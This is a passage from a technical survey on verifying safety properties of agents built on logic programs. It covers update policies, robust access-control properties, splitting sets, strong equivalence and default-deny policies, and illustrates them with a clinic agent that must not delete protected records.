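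People also find it hard to decide which facts and exceptions to represent. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (2026), Scheffers gave five researchers in AI and law, split into two groups, 75 minutes to write rules for recognising fraud. Both groups used the same article of the Dutch criminal code but chose different premises. One treated trickery as a separate element of fraud, and the other treated it as a form of unlawful benefit. The participants kept reconsidering which exceptions to spell out, and one wondered whether an unsupported statement should count as false or as unknown. They were not experts in fraud, and Scheffers deliberately gave them too little time, so the study identifies difficulties but does not measure how often experienced engineers omit something important.

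The police system avoids much of the problem because it converts each complaint into a fixed set of possible facts and asks only about those. A clinic's agent that reads letters and e-mails has no such limit unless its designers add one, for instance by making it refuse to store any fact outside the list until an engineer has extended the list and repeated the check. The agent would have to refuse new rules in the same way, since the check assumes that the rules stay the same.

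## Checking a property when rules can be added too

The check against a list of addable facts assumes that the clinic's rules stay the same. If an engineer knows which rules might be added, the same kind of query can cover them. Suppose the clinic may decide to exempt digitised records:

```
exempt(X) ← digitised(X), adopted
{adopted}
{digitised(r1)}
```

Because `adopted` can be chosen freely, the solver considers the program both with and without the new rule, and the problem stays in coNP. But this covers only additions from a list, and a clinic may not know which rules it will adopt. Agents also delete entries, override old rules, and treat the same message differently depending on what they already believe.

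### Knowledge states and update policies

Eiter and colleagues model an agent whose knowledge base may keep changing forever. A knowledge state ⟨KB; E1, …, En⟩ consists of the initial knowledge base KB and the events the agent has received since. Each event Ei is a finite set of facts or rules from a fixed class of possible events.

Events change the knowledge base only through an update policy, which determines from the current state and the new event which commands to carry out, such as insert(r) or delete(r). The commands may edit a single program or append a new program whose rules override older ones by causal rejection. The agent then believes every rule that is true in all answer sets of the result, so the facts it believes are the sceptical consequences. Eiter and colleagues use the term "evolution frame" for the combination of vocabulary, events, commands, policy and method of drawing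 conclusions.

Their e-mail agent's policy is to insert whatever the agent receives, with a new date replacing the old one. When somebody removes a message, the agent deletes the sender and subject unless it believes that somebody saved the message. The clinic's policy might similarly insert duplicate(X) only if the agent already believes that a clerk has checked X.

Every state has one successor for each possible event, so the possible futures form an infinite tree. With only two possible events, there are more than a million states twenty events from the start.

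### Always and never

Eiter and colleagues state properties of this tree in a temporal language modelled on one that engineers use for concurrent processes. A means "in every future", E "in some future", G "always" and F "eventually". The symbol ∼ means that a formula does not hold, and ⊃ means "if … then". A property that must always hold is written AG a, and one that must never hold is written AG ∼b. The clinic's property is

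AG forbidden(r1).

In the formula AG ∼b, ∼b means only that the agent doesn't believe b. If one answer set contains deletable(r1) and another does not, ∼deletable(r1) is true, even though an agent working from the first answer set could delete the record. Rules also count as formulas in this language, so the engineer can write AG(← deletable(r1)) instead. The agent believes this constraint exactly when no answer set contains deletable(r1).

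A state with no answer sets causes the opposite problem, because the agent then believes every rule, including forbidden(r1). No rule derives `absurd`, so provided no event can introduce one that does, AG(forbidden(r1) ∧ ∼absurd) is true only if every future state has an answer set.

AG forbidden(r1) is false as soon as the agent can learn duplicate(r1), but the clinic wants that exemption. A better specification is

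AG(∼duplicate(r1) ⊃ forbidden(r1)),

which requires protection whenever the agent does not believe that r1 is a duplicate. The language can also express commitments over time. For example, AG(corrected(r1) ⊃ AG forbidden(r1)) means that once a doctor has corrected r1, nobody may ever delete it. The program that treats uncorrected copies as duplicates has this property if the only events are reports of copies and corrections and the policy never deletes anything. If the policy clears out old correction entries, the property fails.

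Eiter and colleagues' e-mail agent violates one such property, that the type of a message never changes. The agent classifies a message as "other" by default and reclassifies it as business if a later update adds the fact that its subject is a project.

### Cutting the tree down to a finite graph

Many states in the tree differ only in how the agent reached them. Suppose the clinic's agent can receive only duplicate(r1) or archived(r1), one at a time, and inserts whatever it receives. Its program then depends only on which of the two facts have arrived, so the infinite tree reduces to a graph of four states. An arrow leads from the initial state to one containing duplicate(r1), where forbidden(r1) fails, so AG forbidden(r1) is false. If the policy instead discards duplicate(r1) until a clerk has checked the file, and no event can report such a check, the graph has only two states and the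 property is true.

It is safe to merge two states if the agent's beliefs match in both and would still match after any further sequence of events. Eiter and colleagues call such states strongly equivalent and prove that they satisfy the same temporal formulas. Matching beliefs now are not enough, since one agent may derive forbidden(r1) by the default rule while another stores it as a fact.

Under causal rejection, two histories that have the same answer sets after every single further update also have the same answer sets after every further sequence of updates. If two histories differ after two more updates, some set S is an answer set for one history and not for the other. Once every rule whose body is false in S and every rule that a newer one overrides are removed from both updates, the remaining rules do not conflict. They can therefore be merged into one update after which the histories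 still differ.

However, that single update may be any program. If an agent learns one fact at a time, it may take two events to reveal a difference between states that one larger event would reveal. An engineer who compares states using only the agent's possible events may therefore have to look more than one event ahead.

Deciding whether two sequences of programs are strongly equivalent is coNP-complete, which makes it no harder than ordinary sceptical inference. If they are not equivalent, a small update is enough to reveal the difference. For sequences that mention 20 literals (statements or their ¬-negations), the update needs at most 22 rules. An engineer who wants to replace a long update history with a tidier program can check once whether both will respond alike to every later update, whatever rules it contains. If they will, verified temporal properties carry over, as long as later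 updates only append programs and the policy depends only on the agent's beliefs and the new event.

Histories can also be shortened directly. Under causal rejection, removing empty updates and all but the latest copy of a repeated rule does not change beliefs. If an agent receives duplicate(r1), then archived(r1), then duplicate(r1) again, the first report can be removed. When all rules come from a finite list, the number of shortened histories is finite but may be large. Eiter and colleagues' upper bound for ten rules is about 20 billion.

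### The cost of checking

Without further restrictions the problem is undecidable, even if an algorithm can carry out every part of the evolution frame. Carrying out an update might involve simulating an arbitrary computer program, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a program halts. Eiter and colleagues find several restrictions that make the problem decidable:

| Restriction | Complexity | What it excludes |
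|---|---|---|
| Updates only append programs, and any difference between two histories shows within a limited number of updates | 2-EXPSPACE-complete | Agents that erase or rewrite old rules, though newer rules may override them |
| The next program depends only on current beliefs and a limited number of recent events, and repeating a rule has no effect | EXPSPACE-complete | Policies that react to distant events the agent has no beliefs about, and methods that trust a report more when it is repeated |
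| As in the row above, and all rules come from a short list | PSPACE-complete | Agents that accept any rule they can express |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPSPACE allows doubly exponential memory. All three results also assume a finite vocabulary without variables, which excludes an agent that keeps registering new records. They assume limits on the size of events and on the memory needed to evaluate the policy.

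Even with 20 basic statements, there may be about 41 million possible rules with four literals each. EPI, a language that Eiter and colleagues developed for writing update policies, avoids this large number because a policy responds only to a limited set of rules. As a result, checking a property in its propositional version is PSPACE-complete, but an EPI agent can learn only rules that its designers provided for.

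PSPACE is still probably harder than the coNP check for addable facts. When facts can only be added, a set of added facts and one answer set are enough to prove a failure. An agent that can also remove facts may pass through exponentially many states before it reaches a violation. A search can follow such a path while storing little more than the current state and a step counter, so it needs little memory but may take a long time. An engineer also can't simply give the problem to a standard model checker such as NuSMV, because describing the possible states to it may take exponential space.

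### Properties that hold in every extension

Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, checks properties without a list of events. A policy is a set of rules about who may do what, and an extension keeps all of those rules and may add any others. A property is robust if the policy guarantees it in every extension. Gheorghiu intends this for policies with decisions still pending, whereas change-impact tools work on finished policies.

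The support judgment ⊩P φ means that policy P has the robust property φ. Its definition builds up from plain statements:

- ⊩P A, for a plain statement A, if the rules of P derive A.
- ⊩P φ ⇒ ψ if every extension of P that supports φ also supports ψ.
- ⊩P φ ⊗ ψ ("both") if every extension of P derives each plain statement that follows from φ and ψ together.
- ⊩P φ ⊕ ψ ("one or the other") if every extension of P derives each plain statement that follows from φ and also from ψ.
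- ⊩P 0 if P derives every plain statement. Gheorghiu calls such a policy corrupt.
- ⊩P ¬φ if ⊩P φ ⇒ 0, so that any extension supporting φ is corrupt.

A statement "follows from φ" in an extension if every further extension that supports φ also derives the statement. The method comes from Tor Sandqvist's theory of meaning for intuitionistic logic, which uses rules of inference in place of models. *Definite Formulae, Negation-as-Failure, and the Base-extension Semantics of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic* (Gheorghiu and Pym, 2022) had already shown that one can treat such systems of rules as logic programs.

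If ⊩P φ and Q extends P, then ⊩Q φ, by the monotonicity theorem. For a plain statement, this is the ordinary monotonicity of rules without default negation. For the other formulas, it holds because the definition covers every extension of P, which includes every extension of Q. An engineer who has verified a robust property therefore never has to verify it again after adding rules.

### From infinitely many extensions to one proof

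A computer cannot inspect every extension of P, but to check an implication φ ⇒ ψ it only needs to inspect P with φ added. If that extension doesn't support ψ, it is a counterexample. If it does, there is a proof of ψ that uses φ as a premise. Any other extension that supports φ then also supports ψ, because it can prove the premise and reuse the rest of the proof.

The clauses for ⊗, ⊕ and 0 also mention every plain statement. Here the search uses a new symbol X about which the policy says nothing, since a proof that works for X works for any statement in its place. The translation into goals for proof search is as follows, where ⊃ again means "if … then":

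| Property | Goal |
|---|---|
| φ ⇒ ψ | φ ⊃ ψ |
| φ ⊗ ψ | ∀X ((φ ⊃ ψ ⊃ X) ⊃ X) |
| φ ⊕ ψ | ∀X ((φ ⊃ X) ⊃ (ψ ⊃ X) ⊃ X) |
| 0 | ∀X X |

Gheorghiu proves that a policy supports a property exactly when this search succeeds. The printed proof has a gap for ⊗ and ⊕, where it treats φ as provable just because something follows from φ. The argument for implication fills the gap by turning "A follows from φ" into a proof of φ ⊃ A, which is all the next step requires.

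Gheorghiu also calls the procedure decidable, which is too strong for the full rule language, since it allows rules inside rules and quantifiers over statements. *What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism?* (Pistone and Tranchini, 2021) explains that provability in this kind of logic is undecidable even when the quantifiers range only over basic statements. A search will find a proof if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. If the policy consists of ordinary rules about a fixed list of objects, the question reduces to intuitionistic propositional logic, which is decidable. Gheorghiu has not yet built a prototype, so there are no run times for real policies.

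### The conference example

Gheorghiu's main example is a system for reviewing conference papers, where PC members are the reviewers on the programme committee. In the notation used for the clinic, part of its policy is:

```
pcMember(alice)
author(alice, p007)
conflicted(M, P) ← pcMember(M), author(M, P)
violation(M, P) ← conflicted(M, P), canReview(M, P)
```

The policy derives conflicted(alice, p007). It does not derive a violation, because nobody has assigned Alice her own paper. But it supports canReview(alice, p007) ⇒ violation(alice, p007), so every extension that lets Alice review the paper also derives a violation.

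This falls short of a prohibition. For the policy to support ¬canReview(alice, p007), letting Alice review the paper would have to make every statement derivable, and here it adds only a violation. The designer has to supply the missing step:

0 ← violation(M, P)

The rule now has 0 as its head, so a violation makes every statement derivable. The policy and every extension of it therefore support the prohibition.

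Gheorghiu's delegation example has the same weakness. A PC member may pass a paper to a sub-reviewer only if the sub-reviewer has no conflict of interest. Gheorghiu concludes that the policy supports

delegate(m, r, p) ⇒ ¬conflicted(r, p),

because any extension that derives a delegation must do so through the delegation rule. But an extension may also contain the bare fact delegate(bob, eve, p007). If a further extension adds conflicted(eve, p007), it derives both the delegation and the conflict without becoming corrupt, so the implication fails.

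The delegation rule gives one way to derive a delegation. To conclude that there is no other way, one has to assume that the policy contains no other rule or fact about delegation, and an extension can make that false. This is the closed-world assumption again. The designer can repair the example by adding

0 ← delegate(M, R, P), conflicted(R, P),

which makes the implication true however the delegation came about.

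### What corruption costs

A prohibition of this kind does not stop anyone from adding the forbidden fact. If someone assigns Alice her own paper, the extended policy derives that she may review it, that she may not, and everything else. The prohibition still holds, but only because the policy is corrupt. Gheorghiu assumes that policies are not corrupt, but extending a policy can make it corrupt. After each addition, the engineer does not have to recheck the prohibition but does have to check that the policy has not become corrupt, much as a verifier of the clinic's program has to check that an answer set still exists. This check is quick for ordinary rules about a fixed list of objects, since a computer can derive all the conclusions and see whether a rule with the head 0 applies.

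The damage also depends on the software that enforces the policy. Under a corrupt policy, software that grants a request whenever it finds a permission lets everyone do everything, while software that refuses whenever it finds a prohibition blocks all work, but no records are deleted. The same choice matters when the policy is not corrupt. Suppose the clinic has the exceptionless rule forbidden(X) ← record(X), and somebody adds the fact mayDelete(r1). The policy still derives forbidden(r1), as the theorem guarantees, but it also derives the permission. The robust property therefore protects r1 only if the software gives prohibitions priority.

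### Pending decisions and combined requirements

Gheorghiu's ⊕ is meant for pending decisions. For example, suppose Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, and an administrator wants to know what follows whoever is chosen. If the policy supports chair(alice) ⊕ chair(bob) ⊕ chair(carol), it derives every plain statement that all three appointments would lead to, so the administrator doesn't have to work through each case. But the policy does not support this formula merely because the appointments share some consequences, as Gheorghiu's example suggests. The designer has to add the formula's translation as a rule, which in effect states that one of the three will be chair.

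That rule causes a problem if Dave later becomes a candidate. Gheorghiu points out that the results proved for each of the other three remain valid, and concludes that only Dave's case needs a new check. But the rule limiting the choice to Alice, Bob and Carol also remains, because an extension can't retract anything. The policy would still derive any conclusion that follows from all three appointments, even if that conclusion would be false with Dave as chair.

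If a policy P supports both φ and ψ, it also supports φ ⊗ ψ. By the monotonicity theorem, every extension of P supports both, so anything that follows from the two together is then derivable. This contradicts Gheorghiu's claim that φ ⊗ ψ can fail when the policy supports both, and so can reveal requirements that fail only in combination. In Gheorghiu's example, a chair's override permits delegation to a sub-reviewer who wrote the paper. To find that fault, the engineer has to check whether delegation implies the required conditions.

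### What each approach can certify for the clinic

Gheorghiu's framework cannot represent the clinic's default rule as it stands, because default negation would break the monotonicity theorem even for plain statements. For this reason, Gheorghiu rejects reading negation as failure to derive. Gheorghiu and Pym relate negation in Sandqvist's theory to failed proof search, but their negations continue to hold in every extension, unlike the clinic's "not".

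Replacing "not exempt(X)" with ¬exempt(X) has the same drawbacks here as in classical logic. Every record needs its own denial, in this case a rule such as 0 ← exempt(r1). Learning that r1 is a duplicate then corrupts the policy.

The restriction also affects permissions in existing policy languages. XACML, an industry standard, has an option called deny-overrides, under which one denial cancels every permit. An added rule can therefore overturn a permit but not a denial, so a final permit cannot be robust.

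An evolution frame can handle the default rule, letting an engineer certify that the agent protects r1 whenever it does not believe r1 is a duplicate, even if the agent deletes entries and adopts new rules. The result covers only the listed events and the given update policy. A robust property needs no list of events and holds even if later rules use vocabulary that does not exist yet. But this guarantee does not apply if someone deletes a rule or if newer rules can override older ones.

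For records under a legal hold, the clinic could combine the two. It would write the prohibition without an exception, then verify that the update policy never deletes that rule or the facts it depends on, and never inserts a rule whose head contradicts them. Every later answer set would contain the prohibition, whatever other rules the agent learned, so the engineer would only have to confirm that an answer set still existed.

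## Keeping learned material from reaching the safety rules

The checks described so far either go through possible additions or require a rule language without default negation. An engineer can also restrict what learned rules may conclude. If nothing the agent learns can derive a statement the prohibition depends on, the prohibition stays in place, and the clinic can keep the "not" in its default rule.

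### The dependency graph

The dependency graph of a program has a node for each statement and an arrow from p to q if p occurs in the body of a rule with head q. An occurrence under "not" counts too. For r1, the clinic's program gives these arrows:

```
record(r1) → forbidden(r1)
duplicate(r1) → exempt(r1) → forbidden(r1)
```

A splitting set is a set U of statements that contains everything its members depend on. If the head of a rule is in U, then so is every statement in its body. If a head has alternatives, such as "p or q", and one is in U, the others must be too. To find the smallest splitting set that contains forbidden(r1), the engineer follows the arrows backwards, as when listing the facts that could affect the prohibition, and reaches all four statements in the graph.

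### The splitting set theorem

A splitting set U divides a program in two. The bottom consists of the rules that mention only statements in U, and the top consists of all the others. Lifschitz and Turner (1994) proved that the following procedure yields exactly the answer sets of the whole program:

1. Find an answer set X of the bottom.
2. Simplify the top. Delete every rule whose body requires a statement of U that is missing from X, or contains "not p" for some p in X. Then strike the remaining conditions about U from the bodies.
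3. Find an answer set Y of the simplified top. The union of X and Y is an answer set of the program.

Suppose the clinic's agent has learned the last three lines of this program:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
expired(r1)
archive(X) ← expired(X), forbidden(X)
purge(X) ← expired(X), not forbidden(X)
```

With the four statements above as U, the bottom is the clinic's original program, and X is {record(r1), forbidden(r1)}. The rule for purge disappears because forbidden(r1) is in X, and the rule for archive reduces to archive(r1) ← expired(r1). So Y is {expired(r1), archive(r1)}. The learned rules can depend on whether forbidden(r1) holds without being able to change it.

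The theorem holds because every rule with a head in U belongs to the bottom, so only bottom rules can derive statements in U. These rules mention nothing outside U, so their reduct depends only on the part of the guess inside U.

A verifier needs only one half of this result, that every answer set of the whole program, restricted to U, is an answer set of the bottom. *From Time to Space* (2026) proves this half even for a language in which predicates can take other predicates as arguments. So if forbidden(r1) is in every answer set of the bottom, it is also in every answer set of the whole program, as long as no learned fact or rule has a head in U. The engineer can enforce this condition by checking the head of each new rule, without running a solver.

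### What learned rules can still do

The theorem does not guarantee that every answer set of the bottom has a matching Y. The clumsy flagging rule passes the test on heads because its head is outside U, but once the agent learns disputed(r9), the top has no answer set. The whole program then has none either, so the prohibition holds only vacuously.

Learned rules can also eliminate some answer sets of the bottom and leave others. Suppose the protected rules allow a choice:

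```
forbidden ← not deletable
deletable ← not forbidden
```

An agent that deletes a file only if every answer set permits it will keep this file, because the answer set {forbidden} does not permit deletion. If the agent then learns alarm ← forbidden, not alarm, the new rule eliminates that answer set, and deletable becomes a sceptical consequence, meaning that it holds in every remaining answer set. Isolation preserves the sceptical consequences of the protected rules but does not prevent new ones, including permissions. This problem does not arise if the protected part has a single answer set. Eliminating that set leaves the program with none, which the agent can detect by checking whether an answer set exists.

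Constraints have the same effect. They have no head, so they all pass the test on heads. *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning* applies the theorem to the other rules and then discards the answer sets that violate a constraint. The engineer can prevent this effect entirely by refusing learned constraints and requiring the learned rules to be locally stratified, because the simplified top then has exactly one answer set for each X.

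In programs with ¬, the engineer should reserve both forms of every protected statement. The splitting theorem treats forbidden(r1) and ¬forbidden(r1) as separate statements, so a learned fact ¬forbidden(r1) has its head outside U unless the engineer puts ¬forbidden(r1) in U. As *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* sets out, the union of X and Y must also be consistent for these programs, and it is not if it contains both statements. Reserving both forms also stops learned rules from overriding the protected ones by causal rejection.

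### How much the clinic has to protect

To isolate the prohibition, the clinic must reserve exempt(r1) and duplicate(r1) as well as forbidden(r1) and record(r1). The default rule uses exempt(r1), which depends on duplicate(r1), so every splitting set that contains the prohibition also contains both. The agent therefore can't be allowed to learn that r1 is a duplicate. If the program treats uncorrected copies as duplicates, the agent can't be allowed to learn about copies or corrections of r1 either.

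It can still register r2, because record(r2) is a different statement and no arrow leads from it to forbidden(r1). A cruder analysis that tracks only predicates would flag every new record as a threat. *Splitting Answer Set Programs with respect to Intensionality Statements (Extended Version)* (2025) extends the splitting method to account for the arguments of predicates as well.

Some programs have no useful splitting set. In the stored-log program, forbidden, exempt and logged all depend on one another, so the only splitting sets are the empty set and the set of all three. Storing logged, which removed that agent's prohibition, would fail the test on heads. *How to Split a Logic Program* (Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a smallest nonempty splitting set and applies it to random programs with three statements per rule and no negation. At about 4.25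 rules per statement, where such programs are hardest to solve, the smallest set contained every statement. People write safety rules with more structure than random programs have, but a few careless rules that feed conclusions back into exceptions can also leave a program with no useful splitting set.

Looser definitions of splitting suit solvers better than verifiers. *Splitting a Logic Program Revisited* (2015) splits a program at any set of statements by introducing new ones, which does not remove the dependence of one part on the other. Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary proposes "generalised" splitting sets, which can contain one alternative in a rule's head without the others. Suppose the clinic's agent learns "duplicate(r1) or misfiled(r1)". The four protected statements still form a generalised splitting set. The procedure computes the bottom, finds duplicate(r1) false there, and derives misfiled(r1).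 The result is an answer set in which r1 is protected. The program has another answer set, in which r1 is a duplicate and the prohibition is gone, but the procedure never finds it. Under Lifschitz and Turner's definition, misfiled(r1) would belong to U, and the engineer would refuse the learned rule.

### Replacing one set of safety rules with another

Engineers also rewrite the safety rules to simplify them or make them faster. Two programs with the same answer sets can still differ after the same addition. For example, forbidden follows from both {forbidden ← not exempt} and {forbidden}, but once the agent learns exempt, it follows only from the second.

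Two programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if P and Q have the same answer sets after the addition of any program R to both. They are uniformly equivalent if this holds whenever R consists only of facts. The pair above is neither. The next pair, which adapts an example from Oikarinen and Janhunen (2008), in *Achieving Compositionality of the Stable Model Semantics for SMODELS Programs*, is uniformly but not strongly equivalent:

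```
P:  forbidden
Q:  forbidden ← audited
    forbidden ← not audited
```

Q forbids deletion whether or not anyone has audited the file, so it agrees with P under any added facts. The two can differ when a rule is added. Suppose the agent learns the rule audited ← forbidden, because the clinic audits every protected file. P then has the answer set {forbidden, audited}, but Q has none. The guess {forbidden, audited} fails for Q because the rule with "not audited" is deleted from its reduct, and the two remaining rules support only each other. The guess {forbidden} fails because its reduct also yields audited.

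Nobody can try every R, but Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001), in *Strongly equivalent logic programs*, reduced strong equivalence to ordinary equivalence in a nonclassical logic called here-and-there. Cabalar, in *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs*, credits Pearce with discovering earlier that answer sets are a kind of minimal model in this logic. Turner later restated the test in terms of reducts. As Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005) describe this version in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*, an SE-model of a program is a pair (X, Y) of sets, with X contained in Y, such that Y satisfies the program and X satisfies the program's reduct for Y. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same SE-models.

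For the pair above, let Y = {forbidden, audited}. The reduct of P is the fact forbidden, so X must contain forbidden in any SE-model (X, Y) of P. The reduct of Q is the single rule forbidden ← audited, which the empty set satisfies. So (∅, Y) is an SE-model of Q but not of P, and the programs are not strongly equivalent.

Eiter and colleagues test finite programs for uniform equivalence by keeping only the pairs (X, Y) in which X equals Y and, among the other pairs, those with the largest possible X for each Y. This removes (∅, Y), because ({forbidden}, Y) is also an SE-model of Q. The remaining pairs are the same for P and Q.

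The test can also reveal redundant safeguards. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) gives an example that fits records under a legal hold:

```
forbidden(X) ← hold(X)
← hold(X), not forbidden(X)
```

The program is strongly equivalent to its first line alone. As long as that line remains in the program, the constraint never eliminates anything, whatever the agent learns.

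Checking strong or uniform equivalence is coNP-complete for programs without disjunction in their rule heads. With disjunction, checking strong equivalence remains coNP-complete, but checking uniform equivalence is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, even though uniform equivalence is the weaker condition. An engineer who wants a quick answer might therefore test for strong equivalence first.

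Strong equivalence is often stricter than the clinic needs, because it requires two programs to agree even under additions the agent could never make. Eiter and colleagues define versions of both notions that limit which statements the additions may contain. Oikarinen and Janhunen describe a refinement by Woltran that sets separate limits for heads and bodies, which suits an agent whose learned rules may use the prohibition as a condition but not derive it. If the engineer isolates the safety rules completely, ordinary equivalence is enough. The splitting theorem implies that two versions of the bottom with the same answer sets give the same results under every top. Even {forbidden ← not exempt} and {forbidden} are then interchangeable, because the agent can never learn exempt.

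### Modules with inputs

Modules let the safety rules use duplicate(r1) through a stated interface, whereas a splitting set excludes it entirely. Oikarinen and Janhunen define a module as a set of rules with input statements, which the rules may use but not derive, and output statements, which they may derive. A module can also have hidden statements, which appear in no other module. To compute the module's answer sets, one adds each possible selection of inputs to the rules as facts.

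Suppose duplicate(r1) is the only input of the clinic's module. The module then has two answer sets, one with duplicate(r1) and one without, and "r1 is a duplicate or deleting it is forbidden" is true in both. The module theorem extends this property to larger programs. If two modules have no outputs in common and no cycle of dependencies without "not" runs through both, the answer sets of the combined program are exactly the unions of one answer set from each module, where the two sets agree on shared statements.

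Unlike the splitting theorem, the module theorem permits cycles through "not". The conditional property would still hold if the agent learned duplicate(X) ← similar(X), not forbidden(X), which makes the exception depend on the prohibition. In *Module Theorem for The General Theory of Stable Models*, Babb and Lee (2012) extend the theorem to programs with variables and note that it underlies reactive answer set programming, in which a solver takes in new information as it runs.

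Moura and Damásio (2014), in *Generalizing Modular Logic Programs*, consider both conditions too restrictive in practice. For the clinic's property, only the condition on outputs matters. If no other module derives record(r1), exempt(r1) or forbidden(r1), then any answer set of the combined program, restricted to the atoms of the clinic's module, is an answer set of that module, for the same reason as with a splitting set. The condition on cycles matters when an engineer replaces a module. P and Q above are interchangeable as modules with the input audited only because this condition excludes the learned rule audited ← forbidden.

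### The cost of isolation

Complete isolation prevents the agent from using the information that would justify an exception. It may have compared r1 with r7 and found them identical, but it can't add that result to the facts the exemption rule uses. The clinic then keeps its duplicates, as it would if the prohibition had no exceptions.

Isolation also preserves permissions, which is as dangerous as storing them. If the protected part allows r1 to be deleted because it is an uncorrected copy, and a doctor later corrects it, the agent is not allowed to record the correction. r1 therefore stays deletable until a person changes the protected part.

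A module with inputs avoids both problems, but it guarantees only that r1 is safe unless the agent derives that it is a duplicate. The clinic can get a stronger guarantee by separating evidence from approval:

```
duplicate(X) ← reported(X), approved(X)
```

The agent may learn reported(r1) as a fact or derive it through any number of learned rules. The engineer lets only a clerk enter approved(r1) and bars learned rules from deriving duplicate(r1), exempt(r1), forbidden(r1) or record(r1). Without the clerk's entry, nothing yields approved(r1), so no answer set contains duplicate(r1) or exempt(r1). Forbidden(r1) therefore follows however much evidence the agent collects. The agent can still use its evidence to ask for a review.

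The approval rule takes up the clerk's time. If thousands of reports arrive and the clerk approves them without opening the files, the agent's reports determine which records lose their protection, just as they would without the rule.

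## Refusing by default

So far, the clinic's programs protect r1 by deriving a prohibition, and the agent may delete any file for which that derivation fails. An approval rule stops unconfirmed reports from blocking the derivation, but if somebody forgets to enter record(r1), the program can't derive forbidden(r1) and the agent may delete the file.

Default-deny changes which conclusion the agent has to derive. Under a default-deny policy, the agent refuses an action unless it can derive a permission for it. For the clinic, one rule is enough:

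```
permitted(X) ← duplicate(X), confirmed(X)
```

Here confirmed(X) means that a clerk has compared the files and agrees that X is a duplicate. The agent may delete X only if permitted(X) is a sceptical consequence of its knowledge base. If either fact is missing, the agent refuses.

### The two versions compared

| Situation | Original program: delete unless forbidden | New rule: delete only if permitted |
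|---|---|---|
| record(r1) is missing | May delete r1 | Refuses |
| r1 is a duplicate, but duplicate(r1) is missing | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent learns duplicate(r1), and it is true | May delete r1 | Refuses until a clerk confirms it |
| The agent learns duplicate(r1), but it is false | May delete r1 | Refuses unless a clerk confirms it by mistake |

Default-deny helps most in the first row, where a gap in the records now makes extra work for the clinic instead of causing it to lose a file. The improvement in the last two rows comes from confirmed(X), which serves the same purpose as the clerk's entry in the approval rule and doesn't require default-deny. With the shorter rule permitted(X) ← duplicate(X), a single false fact would still permit the deletion.

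The new rule contains no "not", so adding facts can't remove a permission the agent has already derived. Added facts can still overturn a refusal, because the agent refuses when it fails to derive a permission. The default negation is now in the agent's decision about what to do instead of in the program.

Default-deny makes it more dangerous for a program to have no answer set. Without one, the original program vacuously yields forbidden(r1) and the agent keeps the file, but the new program vacuously yields permitted(r1). The agent must therefore check that an answer set exists before it acts on a permission. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that follows this principle by refusing after any internal failure, such as a timeout or a missing rule.

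### Facts left out of a request

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, state a general condition on missing facts. A request lists what the system knows about the person asking, the resource and the action. A policy language is safe, in their sense, if leaving facts out of a request never yields access that the full request would not. In symbols, for every policy p,

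if q ⊑ q′, then p(q) ≤ p(q′),

where q ⊑ q′ means that q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more, and a refusal counts as lower than a grant. In a safe language, the software that assembles requests only has to avoid false facts. In an unsafe one, it also has to include every relevant fact.

Their example is a university policy:

1. Faculty members may assign grades.
2. Students may not assign grades.
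3. Anyone who is not a faculty member may enrol in courses.

A student asks to enrol, and the request doesn't mention whether the student is also on the faculty. The answer depends on how the language treats "not":

- With implicit negation, whatever the request omits counts as false. The student is therefore not a faculty member, and the policy grants the request. This is default negation under another name.
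- With explicit negation, the request must state that the student is not a faculty member. It doesn't, so no rule applies and the system falls back on its default.
- With classical reasoning over the whole policy, nobody can be both a student and a faculty member, because the two rules about grades would then contradict each other. The student is therefore not a faculty member, and the policy grants the request.

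Implicit negation can grant access merely because nobody looked up a fact. Explicit negation avoids this and shows the system which fact it still needs, but somebody has to supply the negative facts. Classical reasoning needs no extra facts, but a reader can't understand the rule about enrolment without studying the rules about grades.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi found that the core of XACML is not safe. Their counterexample is a policy that refuses doctors access to a log and permits everyone else. If a doctor's request omits their role, the policy grants access. Crampton and Morisset (2014), in *Monotonicity and Completeness in Attribute-Based Access Control*, likewise find that XACML is not monotonic, and they define a monotonic model in the same style.

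Lithium, a policy language that Joseph Halpern and Vicky Weissman built from first-order logic, does meet the condition. It uses explicit negation, and any conclusion that follows classically from a policy and some facts still follows when a request adds more facts.

The result for Lithium is weaker than it sounds, because leaving a fact out of a request can still gain access that the full request would not. Suppose a Lithium policy permits deleting duplicates and prohibits deleting anything under a legal hold. The policy grants a request that lists only duplicate(r1). If the request also lists hold(r1), the policy implies both the permission and its opposite, which produces an error that counts as a refusal. The theorem still holds because Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's definition does not treat a request that contradicts the policy as containing more information. An engineer who relies on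 the theorem still has to make sure that requests include every fact that triggers a prohibition.

### Deliberate omissions

People may also leave facts out on purpose. Crampton and Morisset (2012) call this an attribute-hiding attack in *PTaCL*. In their example, company A lets its staff open a confidential file unless they also work for its competitor, B. Someone who works for both can get access by hiding the job at B.

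Rewriting the policy alone can't solve this problem. A person who works only for A and a person who hides a job at B send the same request, so any policy must treat them alike. To tell them apart, the system needs to know that the list of employers is complete. Crampton and Morisset's language can use such an assurance. If the data source returns either all of a person's employers or none, the system can tell that a request without any employer is incomplete. It then works out every decision the missing data could lead to, and grants access only if all of them are grants.

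For cases where people can hide employers one at a time, *PTaCL* instead offers a restricted set of operators for building policies. Any policy built with these operators that grants a partial request would also grant the full one. So if such a policy refuses people who work for both companies, it must also refuse people who work only for A.

A policy can be safe even if its language isn't, so an engineer can also test a single policy. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) calls a policy resistant if a granted request is still granted whenever information is added to it, and shows how to verify this. Morisset (2018), in *Efficient extended ABAC evaluation*, discusses a method that considers every way of completing a request, much as the clinic's solver considers every set of facts that could be added.

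### Why a policy can't resist both omissions and additions

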